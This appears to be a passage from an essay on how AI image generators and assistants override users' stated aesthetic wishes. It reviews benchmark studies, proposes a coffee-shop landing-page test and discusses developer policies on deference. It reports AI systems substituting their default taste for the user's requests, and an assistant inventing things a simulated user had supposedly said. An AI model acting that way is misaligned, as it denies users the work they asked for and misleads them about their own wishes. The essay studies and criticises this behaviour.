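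Dai and colleagues also checked whether the model could depict both sides of each contrast. For nationality, disability, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status, it succeeded at both requests in at most 12% of cases, so we can learn little about overriding from its failures there. They had deliberately kept only scenes in which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype, about 39% of their candidates, so these rates don't apply to ordinary requests.

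### Requests for unattractive pictures

Most people want attractive pictures, so a request for an ugly one conflicts with a model's default. In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) took 300 captions of everyday photographs and had a language model add two to four qualities that raters usually mark down, such as blur, bad lighting or a gloomy mood. For example, a caption about motorcyclists leaning into a turn became a request for a blurred, fragmented picture with no prominent subject.

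Ten image generators each made one picture from each original caption and one from its altered version. A language model then judged which picture better matched the altered caption. This test is easy to pass, since the picture made from the altered caption only has to match it slightly better than the other picture does. The table shows how often eight of the ten generators passed.

| Generator | Description | Altered picture matched better |
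|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | General model | 56.0% |
| DanceFlux | Flux Dev with further training for attractiveness and matching the prompt | 36.3% |
| Flux Krea | Related model trained on one team's taste | 78.3% |
| SDXL | General model | 71.7% |
| Playground 2.5 | SDXL variant tuned for attractiveness | 58.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | General model | 70.7% |
| The same, trained with PickScore | Further training on general preferences | 68.7% |
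| Nano Banana | Google's commercial model | 99.0% |

The most useful comparisons are between related models. Further training lowered Flux Dev's success rate by about 20 percentage points, and Playground did about 14 points worse than SDXL. The two-point drop after training with PickScore could easily be due to chance.

Guo and colleagues then gave DanceFlux and Flux Krea pictures by Nano Banana that already had the requested flaws, along with the altered captions, and had each model make new versions. Both models made the pictures more conventionally attractive, DanceFlux more so. DanceFlux therefore didn't fail just because it lacked a suitable starting point. But its training may have destroyed its ability to make such pictures, rather than led it to ignore requests for them. The difference matters to developers because better instructions can't restore a lost ability.

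The researchers also tested reward models, which supply the scores for this kind of training. Each received an altered caption and both pictures, and should have scored the better match higher. HPSv3 did so in only 38.1% of cases, HPSv2.1 in 56.5%, ImageReward in 76.2% and PickScore in 85.1%. BLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and has no training on aesthetic preferences, reached 96.5%, so the captions weren't too hard to understand.

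The pattern was similar for emotions. When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 scored an angry face above a happy version of the same face only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP. A generator trained on HPSv3's scores would learn to draw smiles whatever the prompt asks for.

One objection is that the captions are artificial. Few people ask for several kinds of ugliness at once, so the success rates don't show how often ordinary users have their wishes overridden. Guo and colleagues partly answered this with 2,928 real photographs whose blur, film damage or extreme exposure appeared deliberate. For each photograph, another model generated a clean picture of the same subject. Even when the caption named the photograph's style, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 15. The gap was much smaller when both pictures were AI-generated,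 probably because even deliberately unattractive generated pictures tend to look polished.

Another objection is that blur and noise are technical defects, and that a product should please the majority. Guo and colleagues reply that only clarity could count as technical, and that brightness, realism and mood are artistic choices. A simpler reply is that majority taste is a good reason to make a sharp, cheerful picture when the user hasn't said what she wants, but not when she has asked for a dark, blurred one.

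The results for newer generators limit the conclusion more than either objection does. Nano Banana nearly always complied, and Guo and colleagues report that GPT-Image also handles both conventional and unattractive pictures well. So a model can make attractive pictures by default and still follow unusual requests. The study is good evidence that training a model on a general standard of beauty can make it override such requests, but not that image models in general still do so.

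### Wishes hidden in a simulated user

If the café owner doesn't state her wish, the assistant has to find out what it is. *PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions from ten existing benchmarks in mathematics, science, logic and social reasoning. The questions have correct answers, but people may want those answers explained differently. For example, one patient may want plain, reassuring language while another wants precise medical terms.

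Language models invented 100 users, and the researchers assigned ten to each question. For each pairing, a model decided which of 20 to 25 qualities the user cared about, what she wanted for each, and how much it mattered. A simulated user then answered the assistant's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The assistant had up to five turns. The score for its final answer was

A = Σ w_j · g_j

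where g_j is a grade out of 5 for how well the answer meets preference j, and w_j is that preference's weight.

Each of 21 models answered under three conditions. At *baseline*, it saw only the question. In *discovery*, its instructions told it to find out the user's preferences first. In the *oracle* condition, it received all of them in advance. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the model achieved by asking:

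N = 100 × (A_discovery − A_baseline) / (A_oracle − A_baseline)

For example, if a generic answer scores 3.0 and an answer written with full knowledge scores 4.0, then an answer written after asking questions has N = 20 if it scores 3.2 and N = −20 if it scores 2.8.

N was negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task, or 29.0%. Each combination covers 1,000 user-question pairings, so this is not the share of individual answers that got worse. The best result, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on a set of mathematics problems, was only 40.3. The models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, although they could have asked more.

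The oracle condition controls for ignorance of the user's preferences and shows whether a model can write the kind of answer the user wants. A model that does well there but poorly in discovery either didn't learn the preferences or didn't use what it learned. A negative score doesn't by itself show overriding, because a model can also depart from its generic answer and make it worse. Li, Bose and colleagues suggest that models did this by overcorrecting, changing things that had been fine. To detect overriding, we would need to know whether the poor answers still resembled the model's generic ones.

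The preferences are also questionable. When three people checked which qualities were relevant in 20 scenarios, the language model's selections matched their majority view only 61.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The assistants are also old, and none is newer than the generation of Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A later method, CAPE, found hidden preferences more reliably (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*). It first learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. For instance, users who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. It then picks questions whose answers reveal most about the rest of the user's profile. On a selection of *PREFDISCO* problems, the resulting responses matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a language model trained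 by reinforcement learning to ask questions. CAPE's model of users has about 12,000 adjustable numbers, whereas the language model has eight billion.

But language models invented these users too, so some of the patterns CAPE learned about which preferences go together may come from those models and not hold for real users.

### Random pairings of people and styles

A model can do well in a test with invented users by stereotyping. Suppose a test describes an owner as a young musician, and its writer decided that young musicians prefer dark pages. A model that assumes the same will pass without learning anything about this owner. *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), short for "arbitrary preference mapping", prevents this by pairing people and styles at random.

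The test uses ten traits that show in how users write, such as being enthusiastic or anxious, and ten qualities of an answer, such as being persuasive or casual. Enthusiastic users may want persuasive answers in one run and casual answers, or ones that avoid persuasion, in the next, so what a model has already learned about enthusiastic people doesn't help it predict what these users want.

In the paper's notation, a list a_u records which traits user u has, and a random table C turns traits into preferences:

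p_u = C · a_u

An answer y then earns the score

r = Σ p_(u,j) · J_j(y)

where J_j(y) is a model judge's rating of how strongly the answer shows quality j. The entries in C are as likely to be negative as positive, and they don't depend on the users or the answers. Spohn and colleagues prove that an assistant that ignores its users then scores zero on average, however biased the judge is.

An assistant can score above zero on average only by adapting its answers to the user. Suppose the judge always rates a model's usual answer 8 out of 10 for persuasiveness. The answer scores +8 in runs where enthusiastic users want persuasion and −8 in an equal number of runs where they want the opposite, so the average is zero. If the judge were too generous and gave it 9, the average would still be zero.

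To learn each run's pairings, a system gets feedback from 4,000 simulated users. It then has to infer a new user's preferences from two earlier prompts. In the best method, a small model predicted the user's strongest preference and added an instruction such as "be persuasive". With Qwen-3.5-27B, this method's answers beat the ordinary ones for 64% of users, ignoring ties, and for 69% with four earlier prompts. Retrieving information about similar users achieved only about 54%.

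When Spohn and colleagues supplied the user's true strongest preference, the figure was still only 74%. Ignorance of the preference can't explain the losses in that condition. But not all of them are cases of overriding, because some questions leave little room for style and an ordinary answer sometimes suits the user by luck.

Arbitrary pairings of traits and preferences test whether a system can learn a pattern from evidence when it can't rely on assumptions from its training, but not how well it would serve real people, because some familiar associations are true and useful. Everyone with the same trait in a run also shares a preference, so a system could do well by learning about groups and still misjudge an enthusiastic person who wants something different from other enthusiastic people.

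### A test for the coffee-shop page

These methods combine into a fairly simple test. The tester first has the model make 50 pages from the plain request, "make a landing page for my coffee shop", to find its default. Suppose most are cream with serif headings. The tester then chooses one wish that matches this look and several that oppose it, including lime-green typewriter lettering on black. The test uses several opposing wishes because the result for any one of them could be peculiar.

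The default needs to be measured again on new pages, because a look can dominate one batch partly by luck. Dai and colleagues selected scenes that leaned towards a stereotype, but when they made new images for a sample of those scenes, only 61% leaned that way again.

Simulated owners then send the same request under three conditions:

- **Stated:** the request includes a sentence describing the look the owner wants.
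- **Discoverable:** the request doesn't mention style, but the owner has attached a menu in that look and will answer questions about it.
- **Absent:** the owner has attached nothing and can't answer questions.

The tester assigns wishes to owners at random, so an owner's name, age and neighbourhood give no clue to her taste. Her menu is still a fair clue because it reflects her own choices. The stated wish should describe what she wants rather than what she doesn't, because "Don't use cream" tends to make Claude switch to another fixed palette, and *Exploring the AI Obedience* found that telling an image model to avoid ripples could make it draw them.

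The table gives invented results for two assistants. Each figure is the share of pages with the look the owner wanted, and the averages assume that 90% of owners want the default look.

| Invented results | Wish matches default | Wish opposes default | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A, stated | 99% | 55% | 94.6% |
| Assistant B, stated | 95% | 91% | 94.6% |
| Assistant A, discoverable | 95% | 15% | 87.0% |
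| Assistant B, discoverable | 89% | 69% | 87.0% |
| Assistant A, absent | 92% | 2% | 83.0% |
| Assistant B, absent | 92% | 2% | 83.0% |

Assistant A fails nearly half of the owners who state an unusual wish, while assistant B fails only 9% of them. The two still have the same average score in every condition, because A does slightly better for the other owners, who outnumber this group nine to one. Ranking the assistants by average score would therefore produce a tie.

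The 90-point gap in the "absent" condition shows how strong the default is, not that either assistant overrode the owner's wishes, since neither could have known them. The other conditions show how much of the gap disappears when that information is available. For owners with unusual wishes, a menu raises A's success rate by 13 points and B's by 67.

The controls help to explain A's failures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A produces the black-and-green look on 95% of pages for the hacker conference. When the café owner states her wish, A falls 45 points short, and inability accounts for roughly 5 of those points. If the other failed pages are cream with serifs, A overrode the wish in about 40% of cases. In the discoverable condition, A loses another 40 points because it missed the clue or didn't act on it. A tester could give another copy of the model the menu and ask it to describe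 the style. If the copy answers "green typewriter lettering on black", the model can read the clue, and A probably didn't look at it or treated it as irrelevant.

The test needs enough pages to distinguish real gaps from chance. With 100 pages in each group, chance could easily explain B's four-point gap for stated wishes, but not A's 44-point gap.

### Simulated owners are too helpful

Simulated owners make the test cheap, but they are more cooperative and polite than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated and human customers in customer-service tasks. Agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with humans and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who gave all the relevant information at the start and tolerated the agents' mistakes. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users used polite expressions in 39.2% of their turns, about twice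 as often as people did.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) found that simulated customers stay willing to continue in cases where the real customers were losing interest. A simulated café owner might answer five questions about lettering when the real owner would have left after two. Politeness would do little harm if it affected every assistant equally, but this fault would make the test favour assistants that ask too many questions.

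*PREFDISCO* reduces one of these problems by having its users volunteer nothing. When Bose and colleagues tried a more talkative simulated user, the assistant trained by reinforcement learning invented things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulated user went along with them. In the café test, an assistant could write "As you mentioned, you love cream" and get the owner to agree. To prevent this, the tester should fix each owner's wish before the conversation and score the page against it.

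Even a reserved simulated café owner knows exactly what she wants, but a real one may form her preference while looking at pages. A tester should therefore repeat a sample of the conversations with real owners. If the gap between how well an assistant meets usual and unusual wishes is similar for real and simulated owners, the cheaper simulated test is probably good enough for comparing assistants.

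### Judges that share the default

A model judge may have the same bias in taste that the test is meant to detect. If HPSv3 graded the café pages, it might give a polished cream page a higher score than the black one the owner requested. The test would then reward a model for overriding the owner's request.

Judges can also mistake a familiar tone for knowledge of the user. Spohn and colleagues told Qwen-3.5-27B to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about her. A judge's average rating for personalization rose from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10. When the judge could compare the answer with a description of the user, the rating still rose from 0.81 to 1.78. The researchers then had the judge rate ten narrow qualities, and reversed a random half of the ratings. With this method, the ordinary answers scored 5.52 and the falsely personal ones 5.42, both close to the 5.5 the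 researchers expected from answers that ignored the user.

Narrow questions suit web pages especially well. A program can read the background colour and typeface from the page's code, without anyone having to judge the page's beauty. Some wishes, such as "a bit old-fashioned", still need a judge. Dai and colleagues used two judges from different companies, which agreed on 77% of images. One answered "neither" much more often than the other, but they gave opposite answers for only 0.8% of images, and the gap between usual and unusual requests appeared in both sets of answers. This agreement is reassuring, but the judges may share a bias if their developers trained them on similar preferences.

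### Accepting a page and liking it

Counting how many real owners accept their page without asking for changes is an unreliable test. An owner may accept a cream page she doesn't want because she is busy, doesn't know how to describe what is wrong, or thinks the assistant can't do better. Live correction rates have the same weakness, since they count only the people who objected.

A better method is to have each owner pick a look from a set of samples before the assistant makes anything. After she receives the assistant's page, the tester shows it beside an equally finished page in the look she picked and asks which she would publish. If she chooses the page in the look she picked, her earlier acceptance of the assistant's page was a poor sign that she liked it.

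If she picks the cream page, she may have discovered that she prefers it, or she may have grown used to it. To tell which, researchers could show a second group of owners both pages at once. If owners who received a cream page first choose cream more often than this group does, the order in which they saw the pages explains some of their preference.

This influence could distort long-running tests. Guo and colleagues argue that users who keep getting polished pictures from a model come to believe that good results look like this, and adjust their requests. If they are right, the number of overridden wishes could fall even if the model hasn't improved, because owners would have stopped asking for lime green.

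## How far should an assistant defer to the user?

Suppose an assistant knows that the coffee-shop owner wants a page with lime-green typewriter lettering on black. It can make that page well but would rank a calmer one higher. Most people would probably agree that she should get the green page, since she asked for it and it would harm nobody. They would disagree more about whether the assistant should first try to change her mind and whose taste should decide the many details she never mentioned.

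### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Claude's constitution distinguishes several things a user may want when she makes a request. Her *immediate desires* are the outcomes she is asking for, which Claude should interpret neither too literally nor too liberally. If she asks for a word that means "happy", she may want several to choose from, so offering only one is too literal. If she wants her essay to flow better, she probably doesn't want new content, so rewriting the content is too liberal. Her *final goals* are the deeper reasons for her request. A programmer who wants one bug fixed presumably wants a working program, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. Claude also has to consider her *background desiderata*, which she may never think to mention.

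A user's immediate desires and final goals can conflict. The café owner wants a green-and-black page, but her final goal may be to attract customers, and the assistant may expect the page to put some of them off. Askell and colleagues would have Claude voice its concern and then do as she asks, because users have a right to make decisions within their own lives. If Claude helps, it should either do its best or say where it is holding back. Askell and colleagues rule out even white lies, so Claude shouldn't tell her that it loves the green if it doesn't, though it may keep its opinion to itself.

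OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) reaches a similar position by ranking instructions. OpenAI's own firm rules come first, then the instructions of developers (businesses that build products on the model), then those of users. Guidelines, which include much of the advice on tone and style, come last. Context or past conversations can be enough to change a guideline, even without an instruction from the user. So the assistant could drop its default cream page because the owner's menu uses heavy black type, before she has mentioned style. Truthfulness is harder to change than tone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can change it, so that everyone can see the change.

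When context gives no clue, OpenAI wants models to assume that a user's preferences resemble those of an average, reasonable person, and to avoid trivial questions. For example, if a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume the city in New York and mention the assumption. This approach works well when people share a standard, but it serves users with unusual tastes badly. OpenAI's examples also suggest an exception for personal work. If a user wants a Valentine's card for her husband, the model should ask about the tone and any special memories, because a generic card would hardly help.

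A model that disagrees with a user should behave like a conscientious employee, who may object politely but respects the final decision. OpenAI says the aim is mutual understanding rather than persuasion. In one example, a user wants an opinion on a haiku that ignores the traditional syllable count. In a good reply, the model praises the poem's unexpected details and mentions the syllable count, but accepts that a modern haiku doesn't have to follow it. When a user only wants a text translated or reformatted, the model should change nothing else, though in a chat it may point out other problems.

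OpenAI has revised the document twice since then. The changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* mostly concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about what a model can do, so the rules on intent and taste are probably much the same.

### Literal reading and judgment

Models also vary in how literally they interpret requests. Anthropic describes Opus 4.8 as interpreting prompts literally, particularly at lower effort settings, which limit how much work the model puts into a reply. It doesn't extend an instruction from one item to similar ones or infer requests that the user didn't make. This suits developers because carefully written prompts then give predictable results. But if the café owner asks for green buttons, a literal model gives her green buttons on a cream page, even if her menu suggests that she wants the whole site to match. The model's taste therefore still affects the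 page when it follows her request literally.

For newer models, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) recommends replacing many rules with the model's own judgment. The company removed over 80% of the standing instructions in its programming tool, Claude Code, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. One old instruction was to write no comments (notes in code for human readers) by default. That was wrong for users who liked comments and for complicated passages that needed them. The new instruction is to match the comments, naming and idiom of the surrounding code.

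The two statements are compatible, because one describes how an older model behaves and the other advises developers on instructing newer ones. A developer who tells a newer Claude model to match the surrounding code is asking it to work out how the code's owners like it written. For the café, the model would similarly design a website that looks as if it belongs with the menu and the cups. Giving the model more freedom can therefore lead it to defer more to the user, provided there is something to match. If the café hasn't opened yet and has no menu, the model has little to go on except its own taste. The coding evaluations probably can't show how often that goes wrong, since such tests usually check whether programs work, not whether people like the comments in the code.

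OpenAI is more doubtful that intelligence can replace written rules. In its view, intelligence can do so where success is objective, as in mathematics, but doesn't settle which values should win when they conflict. OpenAI is discussing ethics, but the point also applies to taste. A more intelligent assistant can better guess what its owner likes, but that doesn't settle whether it should follow her taste or its own.

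### What architects, editors and translators leave to the client

People who design for clients have had longer to work out such rules. The American Institute of Architects' code of ethics forbids members to materially alter a project's scope or objectives without the client's consent. The institute's standard contract also has the architect seek the owner's approval of a rough design, then a developed one, and then the documents that builders work from. The client settles the general shape while changes are cheap, and the architect makes most of the smaller choices between approvals. An assistant could do the same by showing the café owner an outline before it builds a finished page.

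Editors usually correct a spelling mistake without comment, but ask the author about a change that might affect the meaning. *The Chicago Manual of Style*, a standard American guide, tells them to respect an author's style even if it is flamboyant or pedestrian. An editor who finds the prose dull may say so, but shouldn't liven it up without being asked.

Translators choose every word of the new text, and the author often can't read it. The International Federation of Translators' *Translator's Charter* says a translation must be faithful to the idea and form of the original. It distinguishes faithful from literal, and allows a translator to adapt the form so that readers in another country feel the atmosphere of the work. In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), Lawrence Venuti argues that English-language publishers and reviewers prize fluent translations, which hide how much the translator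 has decided. A polished default page can similarly hide the assistant's decisions from an owner who knows little about design.

Editors don't always follow the codes. Gordon Lish cut the stories in Raymond Carver's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Love* (1981) by about half. Carver begged him in a letter to stop publication, but the book came out anyway and made Carver's reputation. Carver's original versions appeared in 2009 as *Beginners*, and readers still disagree about which are better.

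An assistant has weaker grounds than an architect for following its own style. A client can look at an architect's earlier buildings and hire someone else, so choosing an architect with a strong style amounts to agreeing to it. Few people choose an assistant for its taste in typefaces, and many don't know it has one. An assistant also has less reason than an architect to resist when the user changes their mind, because it can redraw a page with little effort.

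### Reasons for the assistant to lead

The owner may know little about design, while the assistant has learned from a vast number of pages. If it expects her customers to struggle with the lettering, it would be odd to keep quiet out of respect. But expertise is a better reason for telling her things than for overruling her. The assistant can judge legibility reliably, but it is much less reliable about mood, where even professional designers often disagree. She has also met her customers and knows who comes in at eight in the morning, so she may be better placed than the assistant to predict whether lime green will put them off.

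Leading can also save her effort. People often delegate a task so that they can stop thinking about it, and a designer who wanted approval for every margin would exhaust them. But an assistant can act without asking and still follow her taste. Once she has attached her menu, a page that matches it takes no more of her time than one that ignores it. Saving her effort is a reason for the assistant to use its own taste only when it has no evidence of hers, or when finding out what she likes would take more of her time than the choice is worth to her.

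I think the best argument for leading is that people sometimes love something they would never have thought of.

An assistant that only extended the owner's past choices would keep giving her green and black, and one that relied on a predictable house style would rarely surprise her either. OpenAI asks its models to aim for "delightful surprise" and to take some risks. In one example, a user asks for a witty name for a podcast about property in Las Vegas, and a good reply offers names such as "The House Always Wins" rather than "homes in vegas". Because the user asked for wit, offering a surprising name is also a way of deferring. Without such a request, the assistant has to guess whether the user wants a surprise. A wrong guess matters less when she can reject the result quickly, as she can with an odd name but not with an odd forty-page website.

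### Reasons to defer

A café's website represents its owner, and a wedding speech represents its author even more directly, so audiences take the choices in them to be that person's own. But people have always put their names to work that others helped shape, and perhaps a work is someone's own if she endorses it, whoever thought of it first. That seems right, provided she knows what she is endorsing. An owner who accepts a cream page without realising she could have had another colour has hardly endorsed the cream. Authorship also matters more in some tasks than in others, and few people mind who worded a parking notice.

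People are also entitled to decide their own affairs, even in ways that others find ugly. A defender of leading can reply that people often form preferences while choosing, so the owner's first request is a poor guide to what she would choose after seeing alternatives. That is a good reason to show her an alternative, but using it to replace what she asked for is dangerous, because anyone who claims to know what a person would really want can use the claim to ignore what she says. Isaiah Berlin gave this warning about politics in "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958). On a much smaller scale, Askell and colleagues caution Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

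The owner also has to live with the result. Edith Farnsworth, a Chicago doctor, commissioned a weekend house from Ludwig Mies van der Rohe, who finished it in 1951. Architects regard the glass-walled house as a masterpiece, but Farnsworth complained about the cost and the lack of privacy, and she and Mies fought in court. People do adapt, and she kept the house for about twenty years, but putting up with a house is different from wanting it. Others have a stake in the house too, including the visitors who now tour it, but she was the one who paid for it and slept there.

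### When one model advises millions

The case for overruling someone who has stated a harmless wish is therefore weak. A better reason to limit deference is the effect on people outside the conversation. An architect with odd taste affects a few dozen buildings, whereas a popular model makes choices for millions of people. Its habits can make their results more alike, and the loss of variety may matter to others even if every user is content. Its mistakes also spread further. Café owners can change designers if theirs wrongly believes they want cream pages, but if half of them use a model that makes the same mistake, cream pages appear everywhere and may look like a fashion the owners chose.

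Variety can increase without making users much worse off. Suppose the owner would rate five different pages 9.0, 8.9, 8.9, 8.8 and 8.8 out of 10. An assistant that always made the first would give the same page to every owner with her taste. If it picked one of the five at random, her average rating would fall only to 8.88, and among a thousand such owners, about two hundred would get each page. But if her ratings were 9, 6, 5, 5 and 4, the average would fall to 5.8, and she would give up a lot for variety that mostly benefits others.

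Variety is therefore easiest to defend when the user is nearly indifferent, though an assistant may mistake an unstated preference for indifference. Variety is also no reason to refuse an unusual request, since an owner who gets her lime-green lettering already makes the street more varied.

### Defaults with an ethical purpose

Defaults also affect what people eat and how they travel. Someone who asks for a quick dinner idea may get a recipe with meat, and someone who asks for a holiday plan may get one that begins with a flight. Some people who worry about animals and the climate propose that assistants suggest a chickpea curry or a train journey instead, unless the user wants something else.

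They argue that the assistant has to suggest something because the request leaves the choice open. Its present suggestions reflect common habits, and perhaps commercial interests, that nobody chose on ethical grounds. Many moral views hold that factory farming and flying do great harm, and even someone unsure which view is right should give that harm some weight. Because a model answers so many people, leaning slightly toward less harmful options could prevent a lot of harm. The assistant would explain this default and let anyone opt out.

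Disloyalty to the user is a better objection to a meatless default than paternalism, which is what critics call it. The user believes the assistant is working for her, when it is working partly for someone else. She would object if it picked a recipe to sell a sponsor's sauce, and she didn't agree to an ethical purpose either, even if it is more respectable. The word "paternalism" doesn't quite fit because the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in "Paternalism" (1972), defined it as interfering with someone's liberty for her own good, and a meatless default is mainly for the good of animals and other people.

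Defenders reply that no default is neutral. In "Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron" (2003), Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler use the example of a cafeteria. The director has to arrange the dishes in some order, and any order affects what people eat.

Experiments show that defaults can have a large influence on what people choose. In "Do Defaults Save Lives?", Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, and 82% when they had to opt out. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies in "When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions" and found a substantial average effect that varied widely between studies. In "Nudging Healthy and Sustainable Food Choices", Hansen, Schilling and Malthesen (2021) made a vegetarian lunch the default for people registering for conferences. The share who took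 it rose from at most about one in eight to more than four in five.

However, some defaults are still more acceptable than others, and a developer can choose the one that most users would pick for themselves. Developers can also sometimes do without a default. Johnson and Goldstein had a third group choose with neither answer filled in, and 79% agreed to donate. An assistant could likewise offer a chicken recipe and a chickpea one side by side. It would still influence people by leaving out other dishes, but less than by making a single suggestion. Opting out is also harder in a conversation than on a form, because a recipe doesn't show people that they have a choice the way a ticked box does. The assistant would therefore have to mention its default often enough for users to know about it.

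Someone would also have to decide whose ethics the assistant should follow. Moral philosophers disagree with one another, which complicates the suggestion that it reflect their views. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors for "The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors" (2014). Sixty percent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Even so, 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal.

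OpenAI forbids its models to adopt goals beyond their instructions, including enforcing morality. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to moralise when nobody has asked for ethical guidance, although they do want it to care about people other than its principals. Both positions still include ethical defaults. OpenAI, for example, has models assume, without evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for kindness, truth and human flourishing, which few people would object to.

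An ethical lean, like variety, is easiest to defend when the assistant is choosing between results the user would like about equally. If she would enjoy the curry as much as the chicken, she loses little when the assistant suggests the curry. But if she has asked for chicken, the assistant should follow her request.

### When a business and its user disagree

Many people use an assistant through a company that has its own design preferences. Suppose the café owner uses a website builder whose instructions to the model allow only twelve templates and two typefaces, neither of which looks like typewriter lettering. Anthropic and OpenAI both side with the website builder. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to follow a company's restriction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even an unstated one. Here, the company may want pages that its staff can maintain. OpenAI gives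 developers' instructions more authority than users', and trusts that businesses with overly restrictive rules will be less competitive.

Competition can help the owner only if she knows the rule exists. She usually can't see the company's instructions, and if the assistant silently gives her a serif page, she may conclude that AI can't do better. Askell and colleagues require Claude always to be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. For the café, it would be enough to say that typewriter lettering isn't available on this service. Askell and colleagues also let a company restrict Claude's help but not use Claude against the user, for example by having it invent a deadline to sell her a more expensive template.

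Some conflicts disappear once the assistant considers what a rule is for. Askell and colleagues discuss an operator who tells Claude to reply only in formal English and a user who writes in French. The operator may have wanted English specifically, or may have cared only about formality and not thought of French speakers. If the context doesn't settle it, Claude might answer formally in both languages. Similarly, a website-building company that tells its assistant to use the company's brand colours may be thinking of its own help pages and not its customers' sites. Using those colours on every customer's site would probably annoy both the company and its customers.

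How far an assistant should defer to the user also depends on whose work the result is. When an employee drafts her company's annual report, the company is the author, and its house style should prevail even if she dislikes it. If she uses the same assistant to write a farewell card to a colleague, the card is hers. Ranking businesses above users doesn't settle that case by itself, because the assistant still has to work out whether the company wants its house style applied to personal messages, and few companies would.
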